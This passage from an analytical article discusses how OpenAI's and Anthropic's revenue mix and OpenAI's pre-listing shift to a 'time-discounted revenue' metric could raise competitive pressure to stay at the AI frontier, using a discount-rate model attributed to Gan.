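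The kind of revenue also matters, because some kinds depend more than others on being at the frontier. Someone who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT pays the same however much they use it, and many of OpenAI's 100 million paying users probably don't follow which model leads in coding tests. Advertising depends even less on being at the frontier, but it makes up only about 6 percent of OpenAI's revenue, and the company is trying to win more business customers through Amazon and Salesforce. About 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue already comes from customers who pay for what they use. These buyers are the most likely to compare models, so OpenAI's plan to win more business customers would make more of its income depend on staying ahead.

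OpenAI's preparations for its listing push in the same direction. In early December its president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that until the company goes public, its main measure would be "time-discounted revenue" instead of the number of users. The new measure favours work that earns money soon, and a higher discount rate has a similar effect in Gan's model. If pressure for early revenue made the managers of all three labs act as if the monthly discount rate were 2 percent instead of 0.25 percent, the hurdle would rise from 8.3 to about 13.5. The memo concerns commercial priorities, and nobody has shown that it affects decisions about safety. But OpenAI adopted the measure while trying to convince investors that its revenue will keep growing, so pressure from customers and pressure from investors are hard to tell apart in a company about to list.
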